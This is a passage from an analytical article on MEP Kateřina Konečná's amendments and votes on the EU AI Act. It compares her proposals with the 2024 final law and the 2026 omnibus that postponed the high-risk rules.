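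The number of users matters because even a rare error can affect many people. If a system with 20 million users makes a harmful mistake for 1% of them, it harms 200,000 people. A widely used system is also harder to avoid, and it repeats the same mistake everywhere. But the number of users is a poor measure of how badly each person could be hurt. Film recommendations for 30 million people are less dangerous than software that helps one court decide on prison sentences. Konečná's threshold would not have exempted the court's software, since it only added to the existing high-risk categories. However, it would have made large but fairly harmless systems meet all the high-risk duties.

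Her exception for public authorities is hard to justify by risk, because people can stop using a navigation app but cannot choose another welfare office. Konečná may have wanted to spare public transport services, but the amendment includes no explanation. In IMCO and LIBE, she proposed the opposite in amendment 1432, which would make any system used by a public authority high-risk. Her version of the threshold there, amendment 1450, exempts systems "placed onto the market" and does not mention public authorities. This looks like a drafting error, since it would exempt most of the systems she presumably wanted to cover.

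Parliament also used size, but only to class the systems that recommend users' posts as high-risk on very large social media platforms, which the EU defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users. This threshold is easier to defend than Konečná's because it links the number of users to a particular risk, the influence of a few platforms on what people see.

### Large companies and general-purpose AI

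Konečná did not mention large technology companies or general-purpose models in her speech, and the "corporate dystopia" referred to employers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked in the same debate whether Europe should leave its future to big technology companies. Konečná's position on these companies has to be inferred from her amendments.

Several of Konečná's amendments would have directly affected large technology companies. Amendment 2835 would have raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches from 6% to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Amendment 1455 would have classified as high-risk any AI system without specific, limited purposes, which would include most general-purpose chatbots. She tabled it months before the release of ChatGPT made such systems a central issue in the negotiations.

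Amendment 2638 is more selective. It would create a database of AI systems that feed their results into others, so that the authorities could identify the systems that many others depend on. A code of conduct would then apply to those systems. For general-purpose models, the number of dependent systems is probably a better measure than the number of users, because a fault in one model can spread to products from hundreds of companies.

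Parliament chose separate rules for general-purpose models. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said it had opted for quality standards instead of bans or high-risk status, and warned against "fantasies" of both over-regulation and surveillance. Tudorache, LIBE's rapporteur, said there was overwhelming agreement on these rules among all the political groups. Amendment 1455, by contrast, would have required the provider of a general-purpose model to meet the full high-risk duties even if its customers used the model only to write advertisements.

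Voss thought even the committees' text was unbalanced. He said fear had driven many of the proposals, asked how Europe could catch up with the world's AI leaders under such rules, and called for more exemptions for small companies and start-ups. He and Hahn spoke before Konečná and were not answering her, but their concern about costs applies to many of her amendments. An independent assessment of every high-risk system would have burdened a start-up more than a large company with its own legal department. The 20 million threshold would have been less of a problem, since few start-ups have that many users.

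## Her votes and the final text of 2024

Konečná and Cornelia Ernst tabled amendments to the Act for Parliament's vote on 14 June 2023. At the end of her speech the day before, Konečná said it would be possible to adopt the Act if Parliament adopted these amendments, but that she could not support it otherwise, according to the European Parliament's record of the debate.

Parliament adopted none of these amendments. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the plenary made no changes to the committees' version. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 roll-call votes on parts of the text that day, including ten on the prohibited practices in Article 5 and two on the classification rule that Konečná had criticised. The list doesn't name the members behind each amendment, so it is unclear which votes were on hers.

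### How she voted

Konečná had opposed the Act from the start. On 12 July 2022 she cast the only vote against the transport committee's opinion, which passed 37 to 1 with 4 abstentions. On 11 May 2023 she voted against the joint report of the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) committees. The roll call in the European Parliament's report lists 83 votes in favour, while the Parliament's research service gave 84.

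Four of the six Left members who took part in the May vote, including Konečná and Ernst, voted against the report, and the other two abstained. The remaining three votes against came from the right. One was from Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member who later became a rapporteur for the 2026 law that amended the Act.

Parliament voted on its position in plenary on 14 June 2023. The vote totals don't show whether Konečná voted against it or abstained. A vote in favour would have contradicted what she had said the day before.

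On 13 March 2024 Konečná voted against the final text, as did Ernst. Parliament adopted it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (European Parliament roll call, 2024). Of the 29 Left members who voted, 21 opposed it, 4 supported it and 4 abstained, so the group cast almost half of the votes against.

Czech MEPs were less supportive of the Act than Parliament as a whole. According to HowTheyVote.eu, 11 voted in favour, 5 voted against and 4 abstained. Besides Konečná, the opponents were the three Czech Pirates and Ivan David, who sat with the far-right Identity and Democracy group. Marcel Kolaja, one of the Pirates, and his German colleague Patrick Breyer had both voted for the committees' report in 2023 but opposed the final text, which suggests that they objected to something in the negotiated deal. Konečná's vote doesn't suggest the same, because she had opposed the earlier version too.

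Neither Konečná's vote nor her group's opinion shows what she herself thought of the final law. A roll call doesn't record reasons, and her June 2023 speech was about a different text. The trilogue almost completely resolved one of her main complaints in that speech but weakened other parts of Parliament's position.

### The Left's verdict and the case for accepting the deal

The Left devoted an episode of its podcast *Look Left* to the Act, with Ernst and Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels. In its description of the episode, The Left blames the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft for lobbying against Parliament's attempts to restrain them, and calls the result "a rush job and a law that prioritises profits over people".

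The Greens agreed about the lobbying but still welcomed the law. Kim van Sparrentak, their shadow rapporteur in IMCO, said they had fought an "unprecedented Big Tech lobby" and that the largest models would now have to undergo full testing before entering the EU market. Sergey Lagodinsky, their shadow rapporteur in LIBE, conceded that the protections against facial recognition could have been stronger, but pointed to Parliament's other gains, including the ban on emotion surveillance of students and employees, limits on predictive policing, and a requirement that some users of AI assess its impact on fundamental rights (Greens/EFA (2024)).

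The two rapporteurs had defended Parliament's position and made their case for compromise in June 2023. Tudorache argued that self-regulation by companies was not enough to protect people. Benifei listed new rights to an explanation, to a remedy in court and to collective action, and promised to defend the ban on biometric surveillance against the Council. Just before the vote, Tudorache asked for a strong mandate so that they could return with a text that "meets everyone's ambitions", according to the European Parliament's *Mākslīgā intelekta akts* (2023). They failed to keep the full ban, but both voted for the final text.

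The exceptions for live facial recognition mainly benefit the police, and Amnesty International blamed pressure from the member states for Parliament's retreat, so corporate lobbying is a poor explanation for this defeat. The Left's criticism is more plausible for the rules on general-purpose models and the exemptions from high-risk status, where companies had an obvious interest in lighter obligations.

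The Greens' argument depends on the possibility that, if the deal had failed, the Parliament elected in June 2024 would have obtained a weaker law, or none for years. That is a good reason to vote for a flawed text when the result is close, but with a majority of almost 500, a member could vote against this one without putting it at risk.

### Biometric surveillance in the final law

The final law prohibits live biometric identification in public places only for law enforcement, as the Commission had proposed, and restores three exceptions. Under Article 5, the police may use it to:

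- search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

These exceptions are narrower than the Commission's, with half as many kinds of offence and a threshold one year higher. But "environmental crime" is on the new list, so EDRi's example, the smuggling of exotic plants, may still qualify if the sentence is long enough.

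A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case the police can start at once, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and stop and delete the data if they don't get it. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, and must normally assess the impact on fundamental rights first. Each country decides whether to allow these uses, and can set stricter rules. A country can therefore still adopt the full ban Konečná wanted, at least for the police.

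Identification from recordings is high-risk but legal. Under Article 26, police searching for a suspect or a convicted person need approval from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. This is a large exception, since police often search footage to identify an unknown person. The Act does forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. Police could not identify everyone at a peaceful protest, which was one of EDRi's fears, but they could search the footage for someone who had thrown a stone.

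At the railway station, the results are closer to the Commission's proposal than to Konečná's amendments:

- The police can look for a missing child live, if national law allows it and they have approval. They can also search recordings, and the Act's approval rule doesn't apply there because the child is not a suspect.
- They can look live for a murder suspect but not for a pickpocket.
- The station's operator may look for people it has barred, as far as the AI Act is concerned. The system would be high-risk, and data protection law would make it difficult to run lawfully without each passenger's explicit consent.
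- A shop may not use facial analysis to sort its customers by race.
- An advertising screen may read passengers' emotions, but it is high-risk and its operator must inform them.

The Act also leaves a gap for national security. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The Commission had proposed to exclude only military systems. If an intelligence service ran the station's cameras purely for national security, neither the ban nor the approval rules would apply. A police force that borrowed the same system to look for a robber would have to follow the Act. It is hard for outsiders to check whether the exemption applies, because the authority that claims it usually also keeps the details secret.

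### Emotion recognition and monitoring at work

The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Konečná had proposed banning such AI everywhere, so she got part of what she wanted. The final text dropped Parliament's ban on emotion recognition by police and border authorities and classifies these uses as high-risk instead.

The law did resolve her worry about software that reads a face without identifying anyone. Its definition of biometric data, unlike the one in EU data protection law, includes data that cannot identify a particular person. According to the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban still covers only biometric data, so an employer could use software that judges employees' moods from the wording of their emails. The system that warns a bus driver who is falling asleep is also legal, because the Act does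 not count tiredness as an emotion.

The final Act classifies AI software that monitors and evaluates employees' performance or behaviour as high-risk. It does not impose a general ban on monitoring employees with AI or require their consent. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the workers concerned and their representatives. Parliament had also wanted employers to consult those representatives with the aim of reaching an agreement, but the final article only requires employers to inform them. Unions may still have a right to consultation under other laws.

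The final text is close to Konečná's amendments on labour law. Article 2 allows the EU and its member states to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better against their employers' use of AI, and to allow collective agreements that do the same. A Czech government could therefore try to require consent to monitoring in its labour code. Konečná's amendment 894 would have given countries the same freedom to protect everyone else, but the Act does not.

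### Who decides what is high-risk

The final law answers most of Konečná's complaint that AI used for hiring, dismissals and school admissions would not automatically be high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can still exempt a system that poses no significant risk, but only if it does one of four limited things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
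2. It improves the result of something a person has already done, for example by polishing the language of a finished text.
3. It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
4. It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating documents.

None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Software that scores job applicants or rates employees does this, so it is always high-risk. A program that only checks whether applicants for a driving job have attached a licence would probably be exempt.

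This is stricter than Parliament's test, under which the provider could argue about how severe or likely the harm was. But the final law removes a safeguard, the three months in which the authority could object. The provider writes down its reasons, registers the system in an EU database and can start selling it. Nobody has to check the reasons beforehand, but the authority can ask for them and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

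Under the final law, software that ranks job applications is high-risk, and its developer cannot claim an exemption by calling the score advice. The developer must manage the risks, check the training data for bias and design the software so that a person can oversee it. It can certify its own compliance, although Konečná wanted an independent body to do this. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the system. Applicants who don't get an interview can ask for an explanation of the part the software played if they believe the decision has harmed their fundamental rights. A private employer does not usually have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, because that duty applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

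This falls short of the ban in her 2022 amendments, but judged against her speech, the final law is a clear improvement on the text she criticised.

### Her other demands

The table compares the law with some of the remaining amendments on Parltrack's list.

| Konečná's demand, 2022 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ban on scraping photos from the internet or CCTV to build face databases | Banned, if the scraping is untargeted |
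| Ban on sorting people by sensitive characteristics | Banned for inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data; disability is not included |
| Ban on predicting crimes from profiles or past behaviour | Banned only if the prediction about a person rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Ban on profiling migrants or assessing the risk they pose | High-risk |
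| Ban on assessing creditworthiness | High-risk |
| High-risk status for systems with more than 20 million users | Not adopted, but the number of users can help decide whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" |
| Environmental records for every AI system | Providers of general-purpose models must document energy consumption, with an exemption for some open-source models |
| Maximum fine of 10% of worldwide turnover | 7%, or €35 million if that is higher |

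The ban on predicting crimes covers systems that rely "solely" on a person's profile. A system that also uses one verified fact about a crime may escape the ban, so police forces could easily adapt their software. The ban on scraping is much closer to what Konečná asked for.

### The 2026 omnibus

The EU postponed most of the high-risk rules before they took effect. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including employment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the "digital omnibus on AI", partly because the technical standards companies need in order to show compliance were late.

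IMCO and LIBE adopted their position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The position set fixed dates for the delay, relaxed the rules for products already covered by their own safety laws, and added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. Kokalari, now IMCO's rapporteur, said that Europe should "not punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

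Konečná, by then a non-attached member, voted against, as did six members of The Left, one Green and one member of the EPP, according to the roll call in the European Parliament's report. All ten Patriots who voted were in favour. On this law she sided with The Left, her old group, against the Patriots, her future one, although a single vote cannot disprove her later statement that she agreed with the Patriots most often.

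The plenary backed the committees' position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. Negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May, and the two committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light*). Support was lower in the final plenary vote on 16 June, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). These totals don't show how Konečná voted in either plenary vote.

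The Council adopted the law on 29 June and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. That was six days before the original deadline. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component. European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts Provisional agreement on AI Omnibus* gives both dates. The law also keeps the new ban on non-consensual nudification, which lawmakers took up after a scandal involving the chatbot Grok.

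The bans that Konečná partly obtained, such as those on emotion recognition at work and the scraping of facial images, have applied since February 2025, and the delay does not affect them. But companies that rank job applications with AI have 16 more months to meet the high-risk duties, and the rules for police searches of recordings are also postponed.

There is a reasonable case for waiting, because without standards a small company would have to guess what counts as adequate testing for bias, and might pay for work that it later had to repeat. But waiting hurts job applicants, who cannot yet rely on those tests. They could go without them for longer than 16 months, because the Act exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission proposed moving that cut-off along with the deadline, so an employer could keep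 using CV software bought in November 2027 without the high-risk rules ever applying to it.
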